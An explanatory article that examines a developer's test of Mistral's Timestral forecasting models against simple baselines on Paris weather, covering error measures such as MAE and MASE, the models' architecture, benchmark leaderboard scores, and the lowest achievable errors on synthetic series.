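# An independent test of Mistral's Timestral forecasting models against naive baselines on Paris weather

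## What was tested, and how forecasts are compared with simple rules

Timestral is a family of four forecasting models from the French AI company Mistral. Each model takes a series of past numbers, such as hourly temperatures or daily sales, and predicts the values that follow. In its 15 October announcement, *Introducing Timestral* (2026), Mistral ranked the largest model, which has 209 million parameters (209M), first among comparable models on the field's three main public benchmarks.

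On 20 October 2026, the developer Sam Labbe, who writes on the programming site dev.to as slabb, published his own test of Timestral. Its title begins *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE. I ran it* and ends with his conclusion, "the model was not the variable."

Labbe compared three of the four model sizes with what he calls one-line baselines, which are forecasting rules that need no training and fit in a single line of code. He tested them on recent Paris weather and on an artificial series generated from a known formula, for which the best possible forecast can be calculated. With one summer of past weather, the 209M model did worse than the rule "repeat yesterday". With three years, it beat every baseline by a third, and a 20 MB model matched the 837 MB one. Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026) identifies the 837 MB file as the 209M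 model. At the same four bytes per parameter, 20 MB is consistent with the smallest model, which has 5 million parameters.

Only the title and summary of the post were available, so several details of the test are unknown: the source of the weather data, whether the values were daily or hourly, how far ahead the forecasts reached, how many forecasts Labbe made, and how he measured their errors. Some of these details can determine which method does better, as the definitions below show.

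### What a forecasting model receives and returns

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually evenly spaced, such as the highest temperature in Paris on each day of the year. The forecast origin is the last moment whose value the forecaster knows, and the horizon is the number of time steps from the origin to the moment being forecast. If Monday's high is the latest known value and the forecast is for Thursday's, the horizon is three days.

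The context is the stretch of past values that the model receives when it makes a forecast. A context covering June, July and August contains 92 values if the series is daily and 2,208 if it is hourly, so "one summer" does not specify how much data the model receives.

Older statistical methods such as ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors, usually learn from one series at a time. A time-series foundation model is instead trained in advance on many series from many fields, in the hope that the patterns carry over. According to Red Hat Research Quarterly, the standard test of this is the zero-shot forecast, in which the model is given some history from a dataset that was not in its training data and has to continue it without further tuning. The model's weights stay fixed, and its only information about the series is the history in its context. A tester who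 replaces one summer of history with three years therefore changes only the input, which is presumably what Labbe means by saying that the model was not the variable.

### The one-line baselines

*Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, recommends starting with simple rules even when a more sophisticated method is available. The rules may be good enough, and if they aren't, they provide a baseline for judging the more sophisticated method. They are also surprisingly hard to beat. The chapter cites a 2014 study by Steve Morlidge, who found that across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than assuming no change. The forecasting researchers Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos write in their own textbook, in the section *Some simple forecasting methods*, that sometimes one of these rules is the best method available.

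Four such rules matter here. In what follows, y(t) is the value at time t, T is the forecast origin, h is the horizon, and ŷ(T+h) is the forecast.

| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Last value (naive) | ŷ(T+h) = y(T) | The latest known value continues unchanged |
| Seasonal naive | ŷ(T+h) = y(T+h−m), for h up to m | The value from one full cycle of m steps earlier returns |
| Historical mean | ŷ(T+h) = [y(1) + y(2) + … + y(T)] / T | The average of all known values |
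| Climatology | ŷ(T+h) = average of y(T+h−P), y(T+h−2P), …, with P one year | The average for that time of year |

When the forecast horizon is longer than one cycle, the seasonal naive forecast keeps repeating the last complete observed cycle. Climatology usually averages over neighbouring dates as well as across years, because the mean for a single calendar date over a few years is noisy.

*Low-hanging fruit* matches each rule to the kind of series for which it is the best possible forecast. The historical mean is optimal when values scatter at random around a fixed level. The last value is optimal for a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus a random step, and seasonal naive is optimal when each value equals the one a full cycle earlier plus noise. The textbook also describes a trade-off between the mean and the last value. A new observation barely moves the mean but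 can shift the last-value forecast a long way, which helps if the change is real and hurts if it was a blip.

Temperature doesn't fit any of these descriptions exactly, because it has daily and yearly cycles as well as warm and cold spells that last for days and then fade. A historical mean over three years would forecast the same mild temperature for July and January, so it is a very weak baseline for a weather model. Climatology is a better one, but it needs data from the same time of year in earlier years. A forecaster with only the current summer's data can't compute it unless the tester supplies older records.

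In his summary, Labbe mentions baselines in the plural but names only "repeat yesterday", which can mean two different rules. On daily data it is the last-value rule, which predicts that tomorrow's high will equal today's. On hourly data it normally means a seasonal naive forecast with a 24-step cycle, which predicts that the temperature at 3 p.m. will equal yesterday's at 3 p.m. The last-value rule would do very badly on hourly data, because a forecast made at midnight would predict the midnight temperature for the whole of the following afternoon. Graser used a seasonal naive baseline of this kind when testing another forecasting model, TimeGPT, on hourly counts of available rental bicycles. That baseline repeated the previous day's curve, while the historical average gave a nearly straight line.

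### Measuring the misses

The error of a forecast is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs and averages:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

where e₁ to eₙ are the errors of n forecasts. The signs have to go before the averaging, as *Error measures*, from the same textbook on demand forecasting, explains: a miss of +2 and a miss of −2 average to zero, which would look like perfection, while their MAE is 2. For temperatures the MAE is in degrees, so it is easy to read. It also needs a good number of forecasts behind it, because a single error cannot separate a bad method from bad luck.

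Timestral returns several quantiles for each step, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. To compare the model with a rule that gives one number, a tester has to pick one number from its forecast. The median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, is the natural choice for the MAE because it minimizes the expected absolute error.

The main alternative is to square the errors before averaging (the mean squared error, or MSE), which gives large misses much more weight. This can reverse a ranking, and in a short weather test a single freak day could be enough to do it. *Error measures* gives an example in which ten outcomes alternate between 10 and 12. One forecaster always answers 11, and another follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low. The zigzag forecaster has both the lower MAE, 0.5 against 1, and the lower MSE, 0.25 against 1. If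 one outcome changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the zigzag forecaster still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but now has the higher MSE, 11.25 against 9.

Percentage improvement over a baseline is one minus the ratio of the errors:

improvement = 1 − MAE of the model / MAE of the baseline

If the "repeat yesterday" baseline is off by 3 °C on average and a model is off by 2 °C, the improvement is 1 − 2/3, or a third. A negative result means the baseline was more accurate.

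This is the most natural reading of Labbe's "by a third", but others are possible. If he meant that the baselines' error was a third larger than the model's, the improvement by this formula is 25%. If he used mean squared error, reducing it by a third reduces its square root, the error in degrees, by only about 18%. Different baselines also normally have different errors, so a single fraction can't be the margin over all of them. It makes most sense as the margin over the best baseline, with larger margins over the others.

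### The same rule at two horizons

The strength of a baseline also depends on how the tester uses it. Suppose yesterday's high was 17 °C and the next three days have highs of 18, 20 and 19 °C.

Suppose the temperature is 17 °C today and 18, 20 and 19 °C over the next three days. If a tester uses the "repeat yesterday" rule to forecast one day ahead each day, the forecasts are 17, 18 and 20 °C. They miss by 1, 2 and 1 °C, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 1.33 °C. If the tester instead forecasts all three days this evening, the rule gives 17 °C for each day. The misses are then 1, 3 and 2 °C, and the MAE is 2 °C, which is 50% higher even though the weather and the rule are the same.

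A model with an MAE of 1.5 °C on these three days would be 25% better than the rule if the rule's MAE is taken as 2 °C, but 12.5% worse if it is taken as 1.33 °C. At most one of these comparisons is fair, because the model and the rule should have the same data at the same moment. If the model forecast all three days from yesterday evening, the rule must do the same, and if the rule gets a new reading every evening, the model should get it too.

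*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) describes the same two designs. Forecasts can start from one base time and cover varying horizons, or start from varying base times and keep one horizon. Both designs are legitimate, but a result from one doesn't apply to the other.

A simple calculation shows how far ahead repeating the latest temperature (persistence) should beat climatology. Let V be the variance of daily departures from the normal temperature for the date. Climatology always forecasts a departure of zero, so its expected squared error is V at any horizon. Persistence forecasts that the latest departure will continue, so its expected squared error h days ahead is 2V(1 − r), where r is the correlation between departures h days apart. (This ignores changes in the normal temperature, which are small over a few days.) Persistence therefore beats climatology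 when r is above one half and loses when r is below it.

As an illustration, suppose the correlation r is 0.7 from one day to the next and shrinks by the same factor each further day. One day ahead, repeating the last value has an expected squared error of 0.6V, compared with V for climatology. At two days, r is 0.49 and climatology is very slightly more accurate. At a week, r is about 0.08, and repeating the last value has nearly double climatology's expected squared error.

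"Repeat yesterday" is a good baseline one day ahead, so losing to it at that range is a much less serious failure than losing to it a week ahead would be.

### MASE, and what a score below 1 means

An MAE in degrees is suitable for comparing methods on one series, but not for averaging over many. *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent if the typical value is 2,000 and poor if it is 30. Expressing errors as percentages of the outcome adjusts for scale, but the percentage is undefined when the outcome is zero, and Paris temperatures in Celsius can pass through zero in winter.

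Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to get round this. They tried the usual measures on three real series, two of which contained exact zeros, and the MASE was the only one in their comparison that never came out infinite or undefined. It divides the MAE by the average error of a naive rule on the past data:

MASE = MAE on the test period / D

D = average of |y(t) − y(t−1)| over the past data

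For a seasonal series, D uses the gap between values one full cycle apart. The numerator and divisor are in the same units, so the units cancel and scores from temperatures, sales and electricity loads can be averaged together.

A MASE below 1 means that a forecast is better than the average naive forecast *on the training data*, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model beat the naive rule in the test period, because D comes from the past and only the model's errors come from the test period. The documentation of the forecasting software Yohou is therefore not quite right when it says, in *Forecast Accuracy*, that a model with a MASE of 0.8 is 20% better than the seasonal naive baseline.

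The difference can be large. Suppose the high in Paris changed by an average of 2.5 °C from one day to the next in the past data, and the three calm days in the example above followed. A model with an MAE of 2 °C on those three days has a MASE of 2/2.5, or 0.8. By Yohou's reading, it is 20% better than the naive rule. But "repeat yesterday", with a new forecast each day, had an MAE of 1.33 °C on the same days, for a MASE of 0.53. The model's error was therefore 50% larger than the error from repeating yesterday's high.

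A MASE above 1 can also be misread as showing that a model did worse than the naive rule. D usually measures one-step errors, while the forecasts may reach many steps ahead, where forecasting is harder. A model with a MASE of 1.3 at ten days may still be much more accurate than the naive rule that far ahead.

The remedy is to run the naive rule on the test period as well and divide the model's score by the naive rule's. For a single series, D then cancels, leaving the model's MAE divided by the baseline's MAE, the same ratio as in the percentage improvement. Forecasting leaderboards use a version of this called relative MASE. They divide a model's MASE by that of seasonal naive on each task, then take the geometric mean across tasks. The geometric mean suits ratios because if a model halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, whereas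 the ordinary average is 1.25.

The "0.003 MASE" in Labbe's title is the difference between two of these relative scores. Le Fil IA traces it to GIFT-Eval, one of the three benchmarks, where Timestral's largest model leads a rival called t0-gamma by that amount. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), a release note for another model in the rival's family, explains that GIFT-Eval scores are relative to seasonal naive across 97 test configurations. A lead of 0.003 is therefore 0.3% of the seasonal naive error, not 0.003 degrees or any other unit. Hyndman and Koehler left rankings out of their own comparison of methods because a rank doesn't show the size of the errors, and "#1 by 0.003" illustrates that problem.

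## Mistral's own evidence: the models and their leaderboard scores

The four Timestral models have 5, 28, 123 and 209 million parameters. Mistral put their weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and published code for running them, so anyone can test them as Labbe did. The technical report, *Timestral* (2026) by Petralia, Gavaudan, Joosen and colleagues, describes one architecture and one training recipe for all four. The models differ in width and depth, with 8 Transformer blocks in the smallest and 24 in the largest.

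### From past values to a forecast

Timestral is a Transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models. A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are pieces of words. In Timestral, each token of history represents a patch of 32 consecutive values. One summer of daily temperatures (92 values) fills fewer than three tokens, three years of daily values fill 34, and one summer of hourly values fills 69.

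Before turning a patch into a token, the model rescales the patch's values. It subtracts the mean of everything observed up to the end of that patch and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones. This puts sales in the thousands and temperatures in the tens on a similar scale. It also makes the rescaled temperature of a July day depend on how much history the series includes. In a series that began in June, 30 °C is somewhat above the mean, while in a three-year series it is far above it.

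Petralia and colleagues do not give the model timestamps or the sampling frequency. Unless the user supplies the calendar as an extra input, the model's only information about the seasons comes from the values themselves. A context of one summer contains no autumn and no earlier year, so it gives little indication of how far temperatures will fall in October.

The tokens then pass through the Transformer's blocks, where a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from others. Attention over the history is causal, meaning the token for a patch can use only that patch and earlier ones.

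To make a forecast, the model adds a prediction token for each future patch. These tokens start as copies of one learned vector and differ only in position. Each token draws on the whole history and the prediction tokens before it, and the last layers turn it into forecasts for 32 time steps. A single pass can cover 32 patches, or 1,024 steps, which is about six weeks of hourly values or nearly three years of daily ones. For longer horizons, the model forecasts block by block, treating the medians of earlier blocks as observations.

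### Decoupled Horizon Forecasting

Mistral calls this separation of history tokens from prediction tokens Decoupled Horizon Forecasting (DHF). It helps in training, because the usual way to train a model to forecast many steps ahead uses up some of the history.

The usual way is contiguous patch masking, which Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025) introduced in the TiRex model. Two of Timestral's main rivals, Datadog's Toto 2.0 and Google's TimesFM-3, also use it. Training hides a run of neighbouring patches, and the model has to forecast across the gap. But those patches stay hidden for all later forecasts in the same training series.

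Petralia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series whose patches are numbered from 0. The procedure hides patch 2 to train the model to forecast patch 3 from two patches back. It also hides patches 4 and 5 to train the model to forecast patches 4, 5 and 6, which are one, two and three patches ahead of patch 3. Those forecasts should be able to use patches 0 to 3, but patch 2 is already hidden.

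During training with DHF, patch 2 has both a history token, which holds its observed values, and a prediction token, where the model forecasts them. The prediction token can't use the observed values of its own patch, and history tokens can't use prediction tokens. The model can therefore use patch 2 to forecast patches 4, 5 and 6, even though it is also trained to forecast patch 2.

Mistral can then choose how often the model trains on each forecast distance without removing anything from the history. It can also simulate missing data separately, with gaps of any length instead of whole patches. Under masking, the model receives the same input for a patch hidden for training as for a patch with no data, while Timestral flags missing values inside the history tokens. Timestral's approach uses roughly twice as many tokens during training.

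Amazon's Chronos-2 avoids masking in another way, by letting information flow in both directions across the history, but each training pass then covers only one combination of context length and horizon. DHF covers many starting points and horizons in one pass. The design is sensible, but Petralia and colleagues report no ablation (a rerun with one component removed), so it is unclear how much of Timestral's accuracy comes from DHF and how much from the training data.

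### Inputs other than the series itself

Timestral can also use covariates, which are additional series that help with the forecast but that the model doesn't have to predict. Some covariates, such as measured humidity, are known only for the past, while others, such as a holiday calendar or a production schedule, are also known for the future.

In every fourth block, attention also runs between series, at the same patch position. The model needs to use future values of covariates, such as the calendar, without seeing future values of the target. Suppose the target is electricity demand and the covariate is a temperature forecast. The covariate's tokens can attend to one another across the whole window, including the part after the forecast origin. If they could also attend to demand, then during training a later demand value could pass into the covariate's token for that date, from there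 to one of its earlier tokens, and then into the forecast of that same value. Timestral prevents this by letting covariates with future values attend only to each other. Covariates with only past values don't attend to the target either, which Petralia and colleagues describe as a modelling choice.

None of these mechanisms affects a forecast from a single temperature series. They would matter if a tester added the day of the year as a covariate, which would give the model the date that its normal input lacks.

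### Quantiles and the pinball loss

For each future step, Timestral returns 21 quantiles, at the levels 1%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% and 99%. Mistral trains them with the pinball loss. For an outcome y and a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, the loss is

ρ(y, q) = max[τ(y − q), (τ − 1)(y − q)]

Suppose the model forecasts that the 90% quantile of tomorrow's high is 25 °C, so τ is 0.9. If the high turns out to be 27 °C, the loss is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. If it turns out to be 23 °C, the loss is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. Raising the forecast slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per degree when the outcome is above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per degree when the outcome is below it. These effects balance when the outcome falls below the forecast nine times in ten, which is the definition of the 90% quantile.

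At the median, τ is 0.5 and the loss is half the absolute error. Timestral's median forecast is therefore trained on the same kind of error that MAE and MASE measure, although Mistral calculates the training loss on the rescaled values. The network outputs the median directly and adds or subtracts positive steps to get the other quantiles, so a higher quantile can never be below a lower one.

### Training data and the length of the context

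Mistral first pre-trained the models entirely on synthetic series, with contexts of 8,192 time steps. It then trained them for substantially fewer training steps on a mixture of real and synthetic data, with contexts of 32,768 time steps. The synthetic series combine trends, seasonal patterns and noise, and some include counts, sudden level shifts or changes of regime. TimesFM-3, by contrast, was trained on more than a trillion time points of real and synthetic data, according to PyTorchKR's *TimesFM-3* (2026), an article from a Korean community for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch.

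In pre-training, the context length of 8,192 steps covered only 341 days of hourly data, so no hourly window could contain a full year. The shorter second stage used 32,768 steps, or about 3.7 years of hourly data. Three years of hourly temperatures fit into that context, but only this stage could include windows with several yearly cycles at hourly resolution. Daily data does not have this problem, because 8,192 days are more than 22 years.

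Petralia and colleagues explain the use of synthetic data in Bayesian terms. Let f be the unknown process that generates a series. The ideal forecast is then

p(future | past) = ∫ p(future | past, f) p(f | past) df

It averages the forecasts of all possible processes, weighting each by how plausible the process is given the history. The training data determine which processes the model treats as plausible before it sees the history. A long history rules out most of these, but a short one leaves many that still fit, so the forecast then depends heavily on the mix of series in training.

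This is a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to depend on how much history the model receives, as Labbe found, but it doesn't establish how much is enough for Paris temperatures. Petralia and colleagues measured how the models' speed changes with context length but didn't report how accuracy changes. Labbe's comparison of one summer with three years of history therefore addresses a question that Mistral's published results don't answer.

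### What the three benchmarks contain

Mistral's accuracy claims rest mainly on three public benchmarks. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), most of them at Salesforce, built GIFT-Eval to compare forecasting models across many kinds of data. According to the paper's abstract, the benchmark contains 28 datasets from seven domains, with more than 144,000 series and 157 million observations. The leaderboard has 97 configurations, each combining a dataset, a sampling frequency and a horizon.

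Each entry also gets a score based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), scaled and averaged in the same way as its relative MASE. CRPS extends the absolute error from a single number to a whole forecast distribution. A forecaster gets a good CRPS by putting most of the probability close to the outcome. GIFT-Eval approximates CRPS from nine quantiles.

Qiao and colleagues presented a newer benchmark, TIME, in 2026. It has 98 configurations and uses the same two relative scores. For each configuration, it first averages the errors over series and forecast windows.

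fev-bench, by Shchur and colleagues, has 100 tasks. As The Forecasting Company notes, 42 of them include covariates, so fev-bench also tests how well a model uses additional inputs. It reports skill scores, which are percentage improvements over seasonal naive, so a MASE skill score of 39.5% corresponds to a relative MASE of about 0.605. The second skill score uses the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which divides the pinball loss by the average seasonal change in the context, much as MASE divides the absolute error.

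### The scores

Timestral's 209M model ranks first on all six measures among the models that Petralia and colleagues compared, and the 123M model ranks second. The table shows the largest Timestral model with four prominent rivals. The last column gives the reduction in error compared with t0-gamma, a 256M model from The Forecasting Company, calculated by converting the skill scores back into relative errors.

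| Measure | Timestral 209M | t0-gamma | TimesFM-3 | Toto 2.0 (2.5B) | Chronos-2 | Timestral's error below t0-gamma's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval MASE | 0.6575 | 0.6608 | 0.6668 | 0.6956 | 0.6978 | 0.5% |
| GIFT-Eval CRPS | 0.4460 | 0.4520 | 0.4557 | 0.4759 | 0.4854 | 1.3% |
| TIME MASE | 0.6262 | 0.6370 | 0.6398 | 0.6419 | 0.6620 | 1.7% |
| TIME CRPS | 0.5223 | 0.5340 | 0.5363 | 0.5394 | 0.5563 | 2.2% |
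| fev-bench MASE skill | 39.49% | 37.99% | 37.82% | 32.54% | 35.50% | 2.4% |
| fev-bench SQL skill | 50.39% | 49.42% | 48.99% | 44.42% | 47.28% | 1.9% |

t0-gamma is the closest model from outside the Timestral family on every measure. The lead of 0.003 that Labbe put in his title is the narrowest of the six. It is an accurate figure but the least favourable one available. On the other five measures, Timestral's error is between 1.3% and 2.4% below t0-gamma's, which is still a small difference.

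Mistral wrote in its announcement that the 209M model beat the previous state of the art with only two-thirds of the parameters. That description fits TimesFM-3, which has 331 million parameters. The 209M model has about four-fifths as many parameters as t0-gamma.

Timestral's lead is wider on a fourth benchmark, IND-Eval, which has 187 tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport. Petralia and colleagues ran the released versions of all the models on it themselves, with contexts of at most 4,096 steps. The 209M model had a relative error of 0.646, about 7% lower than t0-gamma's 0.697. The wider lead suggests Timestral's advantage depends a good deal on the kind of data.

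These differences are also small compared with how quickly scores are improving. In mid-September, The Forecasting Company ranked TimesFM-3 first on GIFT-Eval among zero-shot models, with a relative MASE of 0.6668, and its own t0-beta third, with 0.6865. By Mistral's release a month later, the company's newer t0-gamma had reached 0.6608. Its error was nearly 4% lower than t0-beta's, an improvement more than seven times as large as Timestral's lead over t0-gamma.

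### The entries outside the comparison

Mistral's first place on GIFT-Eval is among the 83 pretrained and zero-shot entries it calls comparable. The full leaderboard had 130 entries in mid-September and 153 in October, so assuming the number grew steadily, Mistral's comparison left out between 47 and 70 of them.

The omitted kinds include agentic systems, which use language models or other agents to choose or produce forecasts over several steps, and systems fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training data. *TW3Cast* (Rochet, 2026) describes a fine-tuned system that ranked third of the 130 entries on 14 September, behind two agentic systems. It is a fixed table that assigns a forecasting method to each of the 97 configurations. The method can be a version of Chronos-2, TiRex or Toto fine-tuned for that configuration, or a blend of several models. Rochet chose the methods by testing them on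 data held back from the training portion of the benchmark.

A comparison of zero-shot models can reasonably leave such systems out. TW3Cast's table covers only datasets that Rochet had in advance, and it has no entry for Paris temperatures. Someone with a new series and no time for tuning will learn more from the zero-shot ranking. But calling a model "first on GIFT-Eval" without adding "among zero-shot models" would suggest that it leads the whole board, which Mistral's chart doesn't establish.

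A model's rank can change greatly depending on how the leaderboard is filtered. IBM described an ensemble of its own forecasting models as third among eligible systems on GIFT-Eval. PyTorchKR's *IBM, 시계열 모델 4종의 분위수 예측을 하나로 합치는 Granite Timeseries Ensemble R1* (2026) found that IBM had selected the eligible systems by licence, and that the ensemble ranked 39th among all 153 entries. Its relative MASE was 0.683. Timestral's is lower, at 0.6575, so it would presumably rank well above 39th on the full board.

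Data leakage is a harder problem for a comparison like Mistral's. GIFT-Eval has separate labels for "pretrained" and "zero-shot" entries, and the zero-shot label normally rules out training on the benchmark's own data. The model TiRex-2 has an entry of each kind, with a relative MASE of 0.6777 for the pretrained entry and 0.6973 for the zero-shot one. This gap of almost 0.02 is about six times Timestral's lead over t0-gamma.

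Mistral's 83 entries include both kinds. Petralia and colleagues don't name the real datasets they used in the second stage of training. There is no sign that Timestral trained on test data, but a difference in permitted training data can easily change a score by more than 0.003, so the ranking of the top two models on this measure is weak evidence of which architecture is better.

### First place and a loss on one series

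A relative MASE of 0.658 means that Timestral's error is about 34% lower than that of seasonal naive, on a geometric average over the 97 configurations. This is a large improvement, but the model can do much worse than this average on some tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, and a model's errors relative to seasonal naive are 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.17. Their product is 0.1872, and the fourth root of that is 0.658, the same as Timestral's score, even though the model's error on the fourth task is 17% higher than the baseline's.

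A rival with ratios of 0.45, 0.54, 0.80 and 0.98 would score 0.661, the same as t0-gamma. It would rank second despite beating the baseline on all four tasks, because the leader's larger gains on the first two outweigh its loss on the last. On data like the fourth task's, a user would get better forecasts from the rival, or even from seasonal naive, than from the leader. Timestral's first place is therefore compatible with Labbe's finding that the 209M model did worse than "repeat yesterday" when it had one summer of history.

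TW3Cast took third place with a mean MASE rank of 19.4, which is its average position when all entries are ranked separately on each configuration. A system can place third with that average because the order changes so much from task to task that no system is near the top everywhere.

By the same arithmetic, Timestral's lead of 0.003 would have disappeared if t0-gamma's error had been 38% lower on just one of the 97 configurations, or about 5% lower on ten. Many configurations share a dataset and differ only in horizon or frequency, so the benchmark contains fewer than 97 independent comparisons.

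Some evidence suggests that the lead doesn't come from a few lucky tasks. In head-to-head comparisons, which count every task equally whatever the margin, the 209M model beat each selected competitor on a majority of tasks, on both measures of every benchmark. It is probably slightly better than t0-gamma on data like GIFT-Eval's, but an average difference of half a percent hardly helps in choosing between them for a single new series.

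The comparison with seasonal naive also has limits, because another simple rule is sometimes more accurate. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides benchmark series into eight groups by structure and reports errors relative to seasonal naive for each group. On GIFT-Eval's short horizons, the last-value rule beat seasonal naive in three groups. In one of them, its relative error was 0.873, and the drift rule, which extends a straight line from the first known value through the last, had an even lower relative error of 0.805.

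TimesFM-3 had a relative error of 0.598 in that group, 40% below seasonal naive but only 26% below the drift rule. Across all eight groups, its relative error ranged from 0.506 to 0.698 on short horizons and was higher in every group on medium ones. All the foundation models in the test beat seasonal naive in every group on short horizons, so their advantage over simple rules is real and fairly broad. The size of that advantage depends on the series, the horizon and the rule used for comparison, and a score relative to seasonal naive can overstate the gain over the best simple rule.

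## The synthetic test: a series whose best possible forecast is known

An artificial series can show how much lower a model's errors could have been, because the person who writes its formula knows which part of each value is predictable. A leaderboard only compares the model's errors with those of other methods. Labbe included an artificial series in his test, but his summary gives figures only for the weather. The formula behind the series determines what the synthetic test could show.

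### A typical generator

Nixtla's *Seasonal*, a documentation page for forecasting software, gives a typical formula:

y(t) = base + trend · t + amplitude · s(2πt / period) + ε(t)

Here s is a repeating wave and ε(t) is noise, a new random number at each step. To imitate hourly temperatures, a tester might choose a base of 15 °C, no trend, a period of 24 steps and an amplitude of 5 °C. The tester might draw the noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ of 2 °C.

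A newly generated series can't have been in a model's training data, which is hard to guarantee for public datasets. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to test 22 forecasting models. Only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

### The lowest possible error

Take a fixed cycle with no trend and with independent noise, meaning that past noise gives no information about future noise. A perfect forecaster knows the formula and forecasts the base plus the wave. The error is then the noise itself, and its average size is

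MAE = E|ε| = [2 / (σ√(2π))] ∫₀^∞ x exp(−x²/2σ²) dx = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

No method can have a lower expected MAE, because nothing in the past helps predict the noise. With σ = 2 °C, this minimum is 1.60 °C.

Seasonal naive repeats the value from one cycle earlier, including that value's noise, so its error is the new noise minus the old noise. The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add. The error therefore has variance 2σ², and the MAE is √2 times the floor, or about 1.13σ. Averaging the values from the last k cycles reduces the old noise, leaving an error variance of σ²(1 + 1/k).

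| Forecast | Error variance | MAE | Improvement over seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last cycle (seasonal naive) | 2σ² | 1.13σ | 0% |
| Average of 2 cycles | 1.5σ² | 0.98σ | 13% |
| Average of 4 cycles | 1.25σ² | 0.89σ | 21% |
| Average of 10 cycles | 1.1σ² | 0.84σ | 26% |
| Perfect forecast | σ² | 0.80σ | 29% |

On such a series, no model can be expected to beat seasonal naive by more than 1 − 1/√2, or 29%. A model that beats it by 25% has an error only 6% above the lowest possible. If a model beats it by 40% over a long test, the tester should suspect a mistake, such as including future values in the context.

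In a short test, a model's average error can fall below the floor by luck. The average of 100 absolute errors from a perfect forecaster has a standard error of about 0.06σ, or 8% of the floor. The tester can reduce this uncertainty by generating more data, which isn't possible with last summer's weather.

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested the foundation models Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 known generators, nine of which produce independent noise with no pattern. The best forecast for a series of such noise is its mean or median. Repeating the last value for these series amounts to repeating a cycle of length one, so the 29% limit applies when the noise is normal.

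The limit is different for other kinds of noise. If all values within a range are equally likely, the largest possible improvement is 25%. For the Laplace distribution, which produces large shocks more often than the normal, it is 33%. For any independent noise with a finite average size, it is at most 50%, because the average gap between two noisy values can't exceed the sum of their average distances from the median.

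### Correlated noise

Noise can also carry over from one step to the next. A simple generator of this kind is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each departure from the mean is r times the previous one plus a fresh shock. If V is again the variance of the departures, repeating the last value has an error variance of 2V(1 − r) one step ahead. The best forecast is r times the latest departure, and its error variance is V(1 − r²). With normal shocks, the ratio of the two MAEs is

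√[V(1 − r²) / 2V(1 − r)] = √[(1 + r)/2]

At r = 0, this ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, the same 29% limit as before. At r = 0.7, it is 0.92, so even a perfect forecaster beats the last-value rule by only 8%. As r approaches 1, the series becomes a random walk and the possible improvement disappears. Ghoroghchian and colleagues included a random walk among their generators, and Chronos-2's error on it was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value. That is close to the best possible result, but a leaderboard would count it as a loss to a naive baseline.

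### When the naive rule is systematically wrong

A trend leaves the perfect forecaster's error unchanged but makes seasonal naive worse, because the value from one cycle earlier is now too low or too high. Let d be the change in the level over one cycle. For forecasts up to one cycle ahead, the error of seasonal naive then has a mean of d as well as a variance of 2σ², and its MAE is

MAE = (2σ/√π) exp(−d²/4σ²) + d · erf(d/2σ)

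where d is the size of the change and erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1.

| Change in level over one cycle | MAE of seasonal naive | Largest possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13σ | 29% |
| σ | 1.40σ | 43% |
| 2σ | 2.10σ | 62% |
| 3σ | 3.02σ | 74% |

A trend can also reverse which baseline is more accurate. Without a trend, averaging the last four cycles is more accurate than repeating the last one. But the values being averaged are 2.5 cycles old on average. If the level changes by σ per cycle, the four-cycle average has an MAE of 2.51σ, compared with 1.40σ for seasonal naive.

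A second cycle has a similar effect, but the size of the effect depends on the forecast horizon. Suppose the artificial temperatures also follow a yearly wave with an amplitude of 8 °C. This wave moves by at most 0.14 °C from one day to the next, so it hardly affects "repeat yesterday". Over 30 days it can move by 4.1 °C, so a forecast that repeats the same day for a month can end up wrong by that much.

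A large margin over a naive rule can therefore come from a systematic fault in the rule. Timestral's average error on GIFT-Eval is 34% below seasonal naive's, so the benchmark's tasks can't all be fixed cycles with independent normal noise. Labbe's margin of a third on Paris weather is also more than 29%. If he measured it with the MAE against a rule that repeats old values, either that rule was systematically wrong or the noise wasn't normal.

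### A perfect forecaster and a model with limited history

The perfect forecaster knows the formula, while a model has to estimate it from the context. Two days of hourly values contain two observations for each hour of the day. A forecaster who knows nothing about the shape of the daily cycle can do little better than predict the mean of those two observations, which gives an MAE of 0.98σ.

A forecaster who assumes a sine wave with a 24-hour period needs to estimate only three numbers: the level, the size of the wave and its timing. Fitting them by least squares to n values that cover whole cycles gives a forecast error variance of σ²(1 + 3/n). With 48 values, the MAE is 0.82σ, only 3% above the floor. If a foundation model did better than averaging on such a series, that would show that its training had given it useful information about the shapes of cycles.

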